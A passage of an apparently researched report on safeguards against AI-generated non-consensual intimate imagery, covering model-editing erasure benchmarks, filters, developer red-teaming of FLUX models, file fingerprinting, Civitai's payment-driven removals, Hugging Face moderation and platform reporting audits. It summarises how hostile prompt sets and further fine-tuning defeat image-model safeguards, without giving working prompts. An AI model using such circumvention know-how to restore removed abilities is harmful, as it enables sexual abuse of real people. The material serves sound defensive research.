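A developer can also edit a finished model so that it no longer responds to requests for nudity. One of the newest methods comes from Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*. They make two copies of the model and freeze one. The other receives a prompt for something sexual and starts turning noise into a picture. At every step, the method compares the change this copy makes with the change the frozen copy would make to the same half-finished picture if the prompt had asked for something safe. Training then reduces the total difference:

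loss = sum over all steps of ½ × (edited model's step on the unsafe prompt − frozen model's step on the safe prompt)²

The training also includes harmless prompts, on which the edited model must keep matching the original. Some older methods make the comparison on half-finished pictures from the original model. The edited model soon produces different half-finished pictures that it was not trained on, and its behaviour drifts back towards the unsafe result.

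Zheng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to compare their method with older ones, including SafeGen, which also edits the weights. They took prompts from I2P, a public collection of real user requests, and from four sets that other researchers had optimised to defeat safeguards. The table gives the share of pictures that a detector flagged as sexual.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Real user requests | Four sets of hostile prompts |
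|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 34.69% | 57.75% to 83.44% |
| SafeGen | 11.39% | 0.40% to 21.98% |
| TRCE | 1.29% | 0.70% to 1.99% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.54% | 0.00% to 1.99% |

Progress on this test has been fast. On Z-Image, a newer open model, the new method cut the share for user requests from 10.63% to 1.07%.

The scores depend a lot on the test, though. In a second experiment in the same paper, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures for 54.5% of sexual I2P prompts instead of 34.69%, presumably because the prompts or the detector differed. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports SafeGen removal rates for nudity from 59% to 92%. A model can also score well on safety when it no longer follows prompts well. When Zheng and colleagues applied an older technique to Z-Image to remove seven kinds of unsafe content, the resulting model had an unsafe rate of 1.3%, better than the 4.1% for their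 own method, but its score for following ordinary prompts fell from 61 to 14.

Many tests generate only one picture per prompt, from one random starting point. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) compared 200 pictures from 200 prompts with 4,000 pictures from the same prompts, and warns that safety results from a single starting point are fragile. Users can also retry a prompt. If the failure rate is 0.54% and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 42% chance of getting at least one sexual picture.

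These tests also count sexual pictures of anybody, including people who don't exist. Synthetic intimate imagery needs a recognisable person as well, so a developer could try to remove likenesses instead. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested seven methods of removing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It then trained the model further on unrelated material, with no attempt to undo the removal. With six of the methods, the missing faces returned substantially. In one case, the share of pictures that a face detector recognised as the requested celebrity rose from 14% to 95%. With the seventh method, the share remained low, at 0.4%. Removing celebrities does not protect private people, whose faces the model never learned and whose photographs the abuser supplies.

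For open models, the biggest gap is between the model researchers test and the one people use. Users can restore what a developer has removed by training the model further, and the best benchmark scores come from tests that exclude this. Zheng and colleagues exclude it because they accept that retraining can in principle restore anything. *TEA* (2026), which describes another removal method, also does not test changes to the weights. *Patronus* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even brief further training removes SafeGen's protection.

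Li and colleagues are among several teams trying to make the removal harder to undo. During training, they repeatedly simulate a user trying to restore the lost ability, and adjust the model so that the attempt fails. Their model held up far longer than SafeGen did. *GIFT* (2025) has a similar aim, and Kamachee and colleagues report that its model resisted a good deal of harmful training while still learning harmless subjects. These results show that restoring the ability can be made to take more effort. Creţu and colleagues suggest a demanding standard, that adapting a secure open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Resisting a fixed amount of training in a laboratory falls well short of that standard.

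### Filters on requests and results

An input filter checks the prompt or the uploaded photograph, and an output filter checks the finished picture. Filters can be accurate, but they can also block harmless requests. *PromptSafe* (2025), which adds a learned safety instruction to the prompt, reports unsafe pictures in 1.99% of cases for sexual content. Its average across sexual, violent, political and disturbing content was 2.36%, compared with 8.33% for SafeGuider and 11.07% for a method that edits the model's weights. In SafeGuider's tests, other external filters refused some ordinary prompts, while edited models such as SafeGen always returned a picture.

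Filters suit closed services better than open models, whose users can choose not to run them. Li and colleagues try to address this by building the output filter into the part of the model that produces the final image, so that there is no separate filter to leave out. This helps only if the filter also survives further training, so they harden both parts against it.

X's restriction of Grok in January 2026 is the closest thing to a field test on a closed service. It is good evidence that a company can quickly change what its own model produces in public, but poor evidence of how many fewer people were depicted, because nobody measured the same kind of output before and after.

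### Developers' tests before release

Black Forest Labs has published more about its testing than most developers of open models. In 2025 it released FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor. Its model page, hosted by NVIDIA, describes outside tests of 21 successive versions for synthetic intimate imagery and child abuse material, using text prompts both alone and with uploaded images. The page reports "very high resilience" but gives no failure rates with it, so readers can't tell how often the model failed.

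Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives more detail on the successor model, FLUX.2. The company filtered nudity and pornography out of the training data, then trained the model further to suppress what remained. It hired a firm called Cinder to attack the five open versions with about 3,800 prompts, including requests to undress someone in an uploaded photograph. Human labellers checked whether the person in the result was undressed and still identifiable, which makes the test much more relevant than one that only measures nudity.

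The further training reduced failures by 77% to 98% from earlier versions of the same models. Black Forest Labs also reports that its models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The published chart shows each model's failures relative to the worst one, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, but gives no absolute rates, so a tenfold difference could mean 3% against 30%, or 0.1% against 1%. The company chose the tester, paid for the work and published the summary, and the figures combine intimate imagery of adults with child abuse material.

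Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure what happens after users adapt the models. The company expects that getting around its safeguards will take more skill, data and computing power than with rival models. This is plausible, because users would have to supply what the filtering and later training removed. But the tests can't support this claim, which is the most important one for an open model.

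Other developers disclose far less. Of the ten open video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined, only Nvidia's Cosmos had a published account of tests for sexual content. The developers of CogVideoX said by email that they had filtered and tested their model, but did not explain how. Five of the licences prohibited synthetic intimate imagery. None of the ten reports mentioned a staged release, in which a developer first offers the model as a service, watches how people misuse it, and fixes what it can before publishing the weights.

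### Protecting photographs

Some researchers try to protect the photograph instead of changing the model. Their software makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice but cause an image model to process the picture incorrectly, so that any edit comes out distorted. They test this in the laboratory by comparing edits of protected and unprotected copies of the same photographs.

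Even if a protection did well in such a test, most people would still be exposed. It has to work on models its designers never tried, including future ones, and survive resizing, compression and screenshots. It does not protect pictures already online or those a classmate takes with his own phone. An abuser now needs only one usable photograph, so someone who protects 199 of her 200 pictures may be no safer than before. This approach also relies on possible victims to protect their own pictures, and most of them do not know that anyone is targeting them.

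This protection might be more useful if a social network applied it automatically to every profile picture. The network could apply it to a random half of its users first, then compare how often people in each half reported synthetic images of themselves. With victimisation rates of around 1%, the trial would need many thousands of users, but large platforms routinely run experiments of that size.

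### Detecting fakes and harmful adapters

Detectors estimate whether a picture came from an AI model. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector and then a second one on images from the 4chan request board. The second detector identified as synthetic 2,363 undressed photographs that the commercial one had labelled as real. If all of them were fakes, the commercial detector missed at least 15% of the 15,902 synthetic images, and a much higher share of the undressed photographs alone.

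Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would have a limited role in getting pictures removed. It would not show whether the person consented, and a platform should take down a non-consensual image whether it is real or synthetic. Detection is more useful to a victim who has to convince an employer that a picture is fake, and to police who need to know whether a child in a picture is in danger now.

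A newer idea is to screen the adapters. A model host that relies on names and descriptions can miss adapters with misleading labels, and generating test pictures may be illegal if an adapter makes child abuse material. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, look only at the numbers in the file. Mathematicians can split the correction that an adapter makes to the weights into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

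correction = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where s₁ is the largest strength

The first pattern captures the main thing the adapter learned, and the researchers use u₁ as a compact summary of it. They tested the method on adapters that differed in the age of the people in their training pictures, as a harmless substitute for abuse material. The summary identified what an adapter had learned, and it worked across different base models. It still worked after the researchers added noise to the weights, rescaled them or rounded them, as someone might in a crude attempt to disguise an adapter.

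This could let a host check every upload cheaply and legally, although the researchers haven't shown that it works on real abuse material. It would be less useful for protecting adults. An adapter trained on clothed pictures of an actress contains her likeness but nothing sexual, and the abuse comes from combining it with another model. To stop this, a host would have to check each adapter for real people's faces, whatever its apparent purpose.

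### Provenance marks and digital fingerprints

A provenance mark records where a picture came from. The main standard, C2PA, attaches signed information to the image file. Black Forest Labs adds this information to pictures from its own online service, but for its open models it only links to the standard and leaves other developers to decide whether to use it. Marks are therefore least likely to appear on pictures that people make at home. The attached information can also disappear when someone takes a screenshot.

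A mark may help a victim prove that an image is fake, or help investigators identify the service that made it. Kamachee and colleagues treat provenance methods as a way to understand the problem better rather than as direct safeguards. If marks were common, they would provide much better attribution data than a detector's estimates.

Fingerprint matching looks for copies of a known picture. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets a victim select an intimate image on her own device. The software calculates a short code from the image and sends only the code to participating companies, which compare it with the codes of pictures on their platforms. Similar pictures produce similar codes. Suppose each code has 256 binary digits, and a platform treats two pictures as the same if their codes differ in no more than 31 digits. A resized copy's code might differ from the original's in ten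 digits, while an unrelated picture's would differ in about 128.

The method works equally well for real and synthetic images, and the victim doesn't have to show the picture to a stranger. But she needs a copy of it, which someone who has only received a threat may not have. Someone with an image generator can also make another fake of the same woman in a minute, and its fingerprint won't match the old one. Matching therefore works better against a leaked photograph that people keep reposting than against an abuser who keeps generating new images.

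The LAION dataset used to train Stable Diffusion shows the same limit. LAION had used keywords and fingerprints of known child abuse material to clean the dataset before releasing it in March 2022. Researchers still found such material in it in December 2023, and LAION didn't publish a cleaned version until August 2024. By then, developers had trained models on the earlier version.

The number of fingerprints in StopNCII's database and the number of matches that platforms report are measures of output. To estimate the benefit to victims, researchers could follow a sample of registered images and compare how many copies appear on participating and non-participating sites. The benefit depends as much on how widely platforms use the system as on how well the matching works.

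### Whether safeguards matter when anyone can adapt a model

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can stop unskilled teenagers and also prevent people from producing sexual images by accident, keep this use of AI from seeming normal, and make it easier to write laws against deliberate circumvention. They also think that early choices have lasting effects, because a community that forms around a permissive model produces guides and variants that later users inherit.

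The opposing argument is that casual users rarely encounter a safeguard in the weights, because someone else has already undone it. Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a new model and 50 of them have the skill to restore what its developer removed. The safeguard stops the other 9,950 from using that model only until one of the 50 publishes an easy-to-find variant, after which it stops almost nobody. Customers of a nudify service don't even need to find the variant themselves. On the 4chan request board, Cui and colleagues found 1,451 openly sexual variants circulating. Of these, 587 were for a type of scene or person rather than a named individual, so any number of people could use the same file against any number of victims.

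Few people restored what Stability AI had filtered out of Stable Diffusion 2, but they could easily stay with version 1. Wan had no equally good predecessor, and people adapted it within months. Users seem willing to adapt a filtered model when it is clearly better than the alternatives. The case for safeguards is therefore strongest for models that are much better than older ones, provided that model hosts also remove variants that undo the safeguards.

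Usage data could narrow the disagreement considerably. Model hosts know how soon after a release the first sexual variant appears, how many accounts make such variants, and how many people download them. If a few accounts supply nearly all the downloads, safeguards in the weights will do little unless the host acts against those accounts. Nudify services' records would show whether operators avoid protected models or spend more time and money adapting them. A closed service could count from its logs how many users give up after one refusal and how many keep rephrasing the request, though it couldn't see whether those who left went to another tool.

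FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 offer a good natural comparison because the same company made both and reports much stronger safeguards for the second. Researchers could count sexual and other variants of each on the same host over the same number of months after release. If FLUX.1 had 40 sexual variants for every 100 others and FLUX.2 had 10, that would be good evidence of deterrence, especially if the older model's numbers didn't rise at the same time. Researchers should use the smaller FLUX.2 models, which run on ordinary computers, because the largest has 32 billion parameters and its size alone would put many hobbyists off. They would also need to allow for changes in the host's rules between the two releases.

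## Removal of models by hosting sites and payment companies

Model hosts can delete adapters and other variants from their own sites, although a developer cannot recall an open model. Intervening at hosts is useful because so many of these files are first posted there. Cui and colleagues found that 99.6% of the variants 4chan users shared through one archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, so those two companies had a chance to stop nearly all of them before anyone copied them.

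Hosts also make the files easy to find and use. On Civitai, visitors could search for a celebrity by name and look at sample pictures before choosing an adapter. Civitai sells image generation on its site, and Hugging Face lets people publish "Spaces", free demonstrations that run in a browser. A host that runs an open model for visitors can filter their requests and the resulting pictures, much as the developer of a closed model can.

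Payment companies have power over the hosts. Civitai earns money from memberships and a virtual currency called Buzz, and a card processor that drops the site can cut off much of that income within days, without having to find or judge individual adapters. Card processors are also much harder to replace than some other suppliers. After Civitai lost its card processor in 2025, it took almost five months to restore card payments, and then only for a separate, non-sexual version of the site. In an earlier dispute, described in 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, the computing supplier OctoML ended its contract with Civitai. Civitai soon told users that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images could return the next day.

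### Civitai's notices on paid requests

Before the 2025 ban, Civitai allowed models of real people but not sexual images of them. It put a notice on some paid requests involving real people, stating that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed. The notice also gave the person depicted a way to ask for the request's removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 256 of the 299 requests they classed as safe for work (86%), but on only 14 of the 24 classed as not safe for work (58%). Because the second group is small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

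Civitai does not publish how it decides which requests get the notice. If it relies partly on requesters to disclose that the person is real, those with a sexual purpose have the most reason not to, which could explain the gap. The percentages measure only where the notice appeared, and nobody has tested whether it changed what people requested or made. The notice also included a rule against commercial use, even though it appeared on pages where requesters were offering to pay.

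Some of these requests persisted after Civitai banned them in August 2024. This was a failure of enforcement, because the site could already identify most of them well enough to put a notice on them.

Civitai's database also had a "person of interest" flag that marked models depicting real people. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used it to identify 33,804 adapters of real people, or 15% of all adapters on the site in January 2025. With this flag, Civitai could delete tens of thousands of files at once. The flag is much less useful for adapters of private individuals, such as somebody's neighbour, whom no moderator or automated system would recognise.

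### Payment pressure and the May 2025 removal

Payment companies had tolerated Civitai for years. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in 2023 that Stripe was handling the site's payments while refusing customers in the adult industry. Civitai moved to another provider, Paddle, in August 2024. Meanwhile, Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of the site's images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, although their measure appears to include everything above the mildest rating, such as images showing revealing clothes.

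In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose their services, according to a later company post (Civitai, 2025). That spring, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. The card processor was not satisfied. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) announced on 20 May that card payments would stop that Friday, but the processor, which Civitai did not name, left a day early. Civitai said processors considered a site with user-generated sexual content too risky, even if the content was legal and moderated.

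On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person, clothed or not. The ban covered fan art of a film character if it showed the actor's face. Civitai said it acted because specialist payment companies had made the removal a condition of further talks and wanted it finished that week, and because governments were passing new laws, including the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

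The payment condition explains the timing better than the Act does. The Act had become law only days earlier, its removal duty would not take effect for another year, and most of the deleted files were adapters with innocent sample pictures, not intimate images.

The payment companies' demands only partly matched the interests of the people depicted. The processors that gave the January ultimatum objected to all sexual content, including pictures of invented characters. Civitai refused to remove all of it, and instead removed content depicting real people so that it could keep talking to other processors. Victims could have been much worse off if Civitai had deleted all its pornography and kept its adapters for clothed images of celebrities. That might have satisfied the original processors while still supplying the files that people combine with sexual models at home.

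Civitai reported that the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, a drop of 53%. The loss of card payments probably explains most of the drop, because users then had to pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency. Card payments ended in the same week that the ban on depicting real people began, so these figures can't show the ban's effect.

In October, Civitai turned its non-sexual version into a separate site that accepted cards through Stripe, which had handled its payments in 2023. The main site kept its sexual content. Users could no longer spend the free version of Buzz on sexual images but could still spend it on training adapters, which Civitai classed as safe for work. The new limits therefore restricted image generation on the site more than adapter training.

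The published counts of adapters depicting real people end in December 2024 or January 2025, so outsiders don't know how many such adapters people tried to upload after the ban, or how many got through.

Payment companies put pressure on other hosts too. In July 2025 a rival of Civitai restricted both sexual models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. 404 Media reported that many Civitai users had moved their models there after the May ban. If several hosts depend on the same few payment companies, moving a model from one host to another may not keep it online for long. But the pressure also gives hosts a reason to find ways to operate without those companies. Civitai announced plans for software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of the site under their own rules, so that no payment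 company could shut them down. If that succeeded, victims would have far more sites to contact and no central company to pressure.

### How many deleted models survived

Civitai users began copying models in early May, when the company first mentioned payment pressure. By the end of the month, more than 100 people had joined a group for backing up models, but Civitai removed many files sooner than they expected. Maiberg (2025) reports in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that one member said "many thousands" of models could not be backed up. A prolific maker of synthetic intimate imagery also complained of being affected by the removals. These comments come from a few people in the first days after the ban, and Maiberg expected the disruption to be short.

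In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face. The users gave the files generic names, so searching the site for a celebrity would not find them. People found them through a separate index that the archivists had built. Wagner and Cetinic had given the journalist a list of the deleted models with a digital fingerprint of each file, and the journalist looked these up in the index.

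The same list contained at least 50,000 models, so about a tenth of them had a known copy on Hugging Face two months after the ban. The share that survived must be higher, because people also kept private copies and shared files in other ways. For example, the 156 celebrity adapters that Medeiros and colleagues found through 4chan guides were available as torrents, which people download from one another's computers.

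Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the models in one archive had disappeared from their original host at least once. This is the share of surviving models that a host had deleted, so it is not evidence of a much higher survival rate among deleted models. An archive that exists to preserve deleted files will always contain many of them. For example, if a host deletes 10,000 adapters and volunteers save 630 of them, along with 370 that the host never deleted, then 63% of the archive's files are deleted models, even though about 94% of the deleted models are gone from public view.

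The number of surviving files also understates how much use survived. Volunteers would probably save popular adapters first, and downloads on Civitai were concentrated on those. The tenth of files that reached Hugging Face could therefore account for a quarter or half of demand. Comparing the list of saved files with their old download counts would measure that share, and both datasets exist.

Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published. That is sensible, since a file that nobody has downloaded can't reappear. Deleting old files is still worthwhile if most of them are never copied.

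### Hugging Face's rules and enforcement

Civitai's ban on models of real people almost certainly caused most of the growth in such models on Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 at the end of 2024. Their search would have missed files with generic names, so that count may have been too low, but the archivists moved more than 5,000 files there from Civitai because of the ban.

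Hugging Face's content policy at the time prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but not models of real people. An adapter that reproduces an actress's face could comply with that policy until someone used it to make such content. The company removed some models after journalists sent it links to them, but left others online and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One of the remaining models referred to an actress at the age of 15.

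Hugging Face could have compared the fingerprints of the deleted Civitai files with those in its own catalogue to find many of the copies without waiting for reports. This method would miss altered files and new adapters.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got Hugging Face to change its terms. Under the new terms, announced in November 2025, account holders must take steps to stop people from using their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material (eSafety, 2025). eSafety had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to make such material, including depictions of real children. Hugging Face must enforce the terms when it learns of a breach, and could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't take appropriate action.

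eSafety's account is better evidence of a regulator's influence than Civitai's mention of new laws, because eSafety dealt with Hugging Face directly and described the change that followed. The account shows that the rules changed, but it does not show that abuse fell. The new terms also don't address synthetic intimate imagery of adults, so they give Hugging Face no new reason to remove the thousands of adapters that depict adult women.

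Eight months later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined image-editing tools that run on the site. Moon (2026) reports in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* that seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces complied with test requests as of 25 June. The article summarises this as a majority of Hugging Face's "models" complying, which is far too broad, because the test covered only a few popular tools on a site that hosted 1.5 million Spaces and over 2.9 million models.

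AI Forensics also created its own Spaces and monitored requests to them. It reports that 73% of the requests were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Together, these figures imply that about 61% of all monitored requests did so. AI Forensics put the share that targeted a minor at 6.7%. The new terms were supposed to prevent this kind of misuse. The requests went to particular image tools, so the figures can't be extrapolated to Hugging Face as a whole, and they don't measure how many images were produced.

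The most serious finding for Hugging Face is that only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation. The company could require a filter on every tool that runs on its site. Two days after the report, a U.S. senator wrote to the company to ask what review a Space had to pass before the public could use it (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### Whether removal reduced abuse or moved the files

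Medeiros and colleagues provide the only count of activity soon after Civitai's ban. On the 4chan board they studied, mentions of adapters, models and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. They suggest that Civitai's removal of models of real people may have led people to share these resources on 4chan instead.

Their data, which begin on 9 June, can't test this because Civitai had announced the removal 18 days earlier. Mentions could have been higher in April than in August, or half as high. The June figure covers only 22 days. If the monthly figures are totals, as they appear to be, July's would be 41% higher than June's even at the same daily rate. The shorter June count can't explain why mentions fell after August, so there probably was some real change, but it may have been small.

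Other events in those weeks could also have caused it. The rival host restricted celebrity models in July. At the end of that month, Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's image generator, because Stability AI had prohibited sexually explicit uses. Either change would have given people a reason to look for files and advice elsewhere.

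In July, one user on the board wrote that people had been making new private adapters since the ban, but that adapters of two celebrities could not be found. This suggests that the files moved, but that even someone who knew where to look couldn't get all of them. After the ban, comments on the board mentioned file-sharing services more than twice as often as model hosts (4,014 against 1,730), although this may also have been true before the ban.

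Removal could also lead some determined users to start making content themselves instead of giving up, since the board's regulars teach newcomers. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who started posting generated content after taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who gave advice or shared resources. They don't report how many users had similar interactions and never made anything, so the teaching may not have caused the change.

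Civitai's ban probably made celebrity adapters noticeably harder for casual users to get but did little to stop committed users. Casual users lost a searchable catalogue with pictures and were left with scattered files that had meaningless names. People in the archiving groups lost much less. The ban probably changed very little for private people, because few adapters depict them.

The ban's effect on abuse depends on how many images casual users had been making, which nobody has measured. If a few committed makers produced most of the imagery, the ban could, for example, cut the number of people with access by 80% but the number of images by only 10%.

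### Data that would settle the question

File fingerprints let researchers follow the same adapter from one site to another. Combining download records from Civitai, Hugging Face and other hosts with counts of new images on forums could help researchers distinguish between the two explanations, which predict different results.

| What to compare before and after the ban | If removal deters casual users | If the files only move |
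|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the same adapters across all sites | A large, lasting fall | A short fall, then recovery |
| Number of people downloading them | A large fall | Little change |
| New adapters of real people on all sites | Fewer in total | About as many, on different sites |
| New images of women whose adapters disappeared | A fall compared with women whose adapters survived | No difference, because users find or make replacements |

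The "before" period should end before spring 2025, when Civitai started making models of real people harder to find. It should at least exclude May, when users were rushing to save files, because comparing May with June would exaggerate the drop in downloads. "Celebrity" models averaged roughly 570,000 downloads a month between November 2022 and December 2024, but a monthly series would be a much better baseline than this average because the site was growing. Adapters of fictional characters would make a good comparison group for activity on Civitai, since the loss of card payments affected their users too but the ban on real people did not.

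The comparison in the table's last row would come closest to measuring abuse. Suppose that before the ban, forums received 100 new images a week of women whose adapters would survive it and 100 of women whose adapters would disappear. If the first number rose to 110 after the ban and the second fell to 60, losing the adapters would have prevented about 50 images a week. Researchers would have to match the women by their earlier popularity, since volunteers probably saved the most popular adapters. They would also have to check whether users had switched from one woman to another. If so, some of the rise from 100 to 110 would be displaced abuse, and the estimate of 50 would be too high.

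Medeiros and colleagues collected their threads from a public archive, so it may be possible to extend their series back to 2024. This would be the easiest first step and would at least show whether the rise in July and August was unusual.

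## Removal of images, search results and apps by platforms

Deleting an adapter makes new images harder to create but doesn't remove those already posted on social networks and forums, which people find through search engines. Nudify services get customers through advertisements, referral links and app stores. The companies that run these channels can remove an image or a service without knowing whether an open or a closed model was used, so their measures could reduce the harm from both.

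### An audit of X's reporting forms

The best evidence on removal comes from an experiment in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used an image generator to create nude pictures of five women and checked that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. After waiting at least ten days to see whether X would remove any unprompted, they reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five as copyright infringement.

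| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed within 21 days | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | None removed | 20.3 hours |
| Accounts suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

X's policy called for permanently suspending the original poster of non-consensual intimate images, but X neither suspended nor warned the five accounts reported for nudity.

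X probably did not decide on each of the 25 reports in each group separately. It removed all the copyright-reported copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only five decisions per group. The difference between the forms would still be convincing, because a split of five to none would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. But five decisions are too few to show that X never acted on nudity reports, since the true removal rate could have been as high as about 45%.

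X also required official identification with a nudity report but not with a copyright report, and no such identification exists for an invented woman. If X was discarding reports without valid identification, real victims' reports may have been more successful. However, X never asked for more information about the nudity reports, although it did when the researchers tested a copyright report that was too short. The pictures averaged only eight views, and X might respond faster to a post that thousands of people are seeing.

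Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of synthetic imagery. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to the person who took it, so a woman may have a claim if an abuser altered her selfie but usually not if a friend took the picture. X also passes the name and address of anyone who files a copyright report to whoever posted the image, who may be the abuser. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the copyright takedown procedure exists to protect copyright holders.

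Since 19 May 2026, U.S. law has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, expects this to help with the failure the audit found, but warns that rushed removals could take down legitimate material (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the audit since the requirement began. A repeat should include false reports about harmless pictures, because otherwise a platform that deletes everything reported would get a perfect score.

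Techdirt (2026) called on platforms to add removals under the new law to their transparency reports, partly to show whether people are abusing the system. Platforms would also need to publish how many requests they received, how many they rejected and how long each removal took.

### What reporting is like for victims

Victims often have to keep dealing with reports after one post is removed. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people in the United States between April and August 2025. Ten could say how long it took until they could stop dealing with reports. Three finished within a day, while the other seven took between several months and two or three years. These times don't show when the last copy disappeared, because some participants avoid looking for new ones.

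One participant's photographs had been stolen from Snapchat and posted on sites dedicated to such material. The participant asked Google four to six times, two or three days apart, to remove the results, because the sites kept re-uploading the pictures. For each request, they had to find the pictures and take screenshots. Another participant's photograph stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, by which time people had copied it to other sites. She wanted platforms to hide reported images while reviewing them.

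Some reports led to weak penalties or backfired. When someone impersonated a participant on Instagram, the participant got 10 to 15 friends to report the account, and Instagram disabled it for three days. Moderators on Discord banned a girl for several days after she reported a man for seeking sexual images of her. When she later reported abuse to Reddit, she left out details for fear of being banned again. The few participants with lawyers found platforms much more responsive, but most victims can't afford a lawyer.

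The researchers recruited partly through an advocacy organisation and looked for people who had dealt with several platforms, so these cases are probably harder than average. But the study excluded people who gave up before filing a report. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan and Jo, 2026) also describes reporting systems as opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

Most of the cases described in the interviews involve real photographs. With synthetic imagery, the abuser can keep making new pictures, so a platform could meet a 48-hour deadline every time without giving the victim much relief. If someone posts 30 pictures of her over 90 days, with no two online at the same time, and each stays up for 48 hours, there is a picture of her online for 60 of those days. Compliance figures should therefore come with a measure of how often the same person has to report again.

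### Search results and copies

A search engine can delist a page, which removes it from the results, or demote it, which moves it further down. The page stays online either way, but fewer people may see it. Google said in July 2024 that changes it made that year had reduced exposure to explicit image results by more than 70% on searches for fakes of named people.

This figure is closer to an outcome than a count of delisted pages is, because it measures what users were shown. But Google did not publish the number of searches or its method, so nobody outside the company can check the figure or convert it into a number of views. It also covers only people who looked for this material through Google. It leaves out people who go directly to a site they already know, and people who search only for a victim's name, as an employer might.

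Researchers could estimate the effect of demotion from the sites' traffic. If a site lost 50,000 monthly visits from search engines but gained 10,000 from people typing in its address, demotion would have reduced its traffic by 40,000 visits a month. Analytics companies already estimate where a site's visitors come from, so researchers could do this without Google's help.

Fingerprint matching could spare victims from reporting every copy. Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019) describes an early version, in which people who feared that someone would post a photograph could submit it to the company in advance. StopNCII later removed the need to hand over the picture. Search engines have also used StopNCII's database. Microsoft said that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search by the end of August 2024. That figure doesn't show how many victims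 were affected or how many of the images were synthetic.

Platforms have been uneven in adopting matching. According to an expert quoted in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Meta was the first company to use it to find copies of known intimate images of adults. X apparently wasn't doing so when Li and colleagues prepared their 2024 audit. In a preliminary test, they posted the same picture twice and reported one copy, and X left the other up even when both came from the same account. Exact copies are the easiest to match, since even a simple fingerprint is enough to identify them.

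U.S. law now requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find such duplicates. Even platforms that fully complied would miss much of this imagery because, as Indicator points out, it circulates in private groups and disappearing messages. Umbach and colleagues suggest exploring carefully designed face-recognition tools that would let victims find images they don't know about. These tools could help find new fakes as well as copies, but a stalker could also use them to search for someone else's pictures unless the operator checked who was searching.

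### Advertisements for nudify services

Meta bans advertisements for nudify services, and in June 2025 it sued the company behind a network of them, according to reporting cited by Ding and colleagues. A lawsuit can hurt an advertiser far more than losing one account, which is easy to replace. The suit's effect on abuse is unknown. Traffic to the leading nudify websites did not collapse afterwards, but the suit targeted only one company.

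Meta could measure the effect much better than outsiders. It knows how many people saw and clicked on advertisements for these services each month, including ones it later removed. A sharp and lasting fall in clicks after the suit would be good evidence that fewer people reached the services through Meta.

Apple and Google also sell ads in their app stores. 404 Media reports that in the Tech Transparency Project's second investigation, published in April 2026, ads for nudify apps were the top result in three searches of Apple's store, and Google displayed a row of them that included some of the most explicit apps. In October, the group found that both companies were still showing such ads to accounts registered to a 13-year-old. Apple and Google approve these apps and take money to promote them, so they have less excuse for the ads than for an app that a user happens to find.

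### Apps that Apple and Google removed

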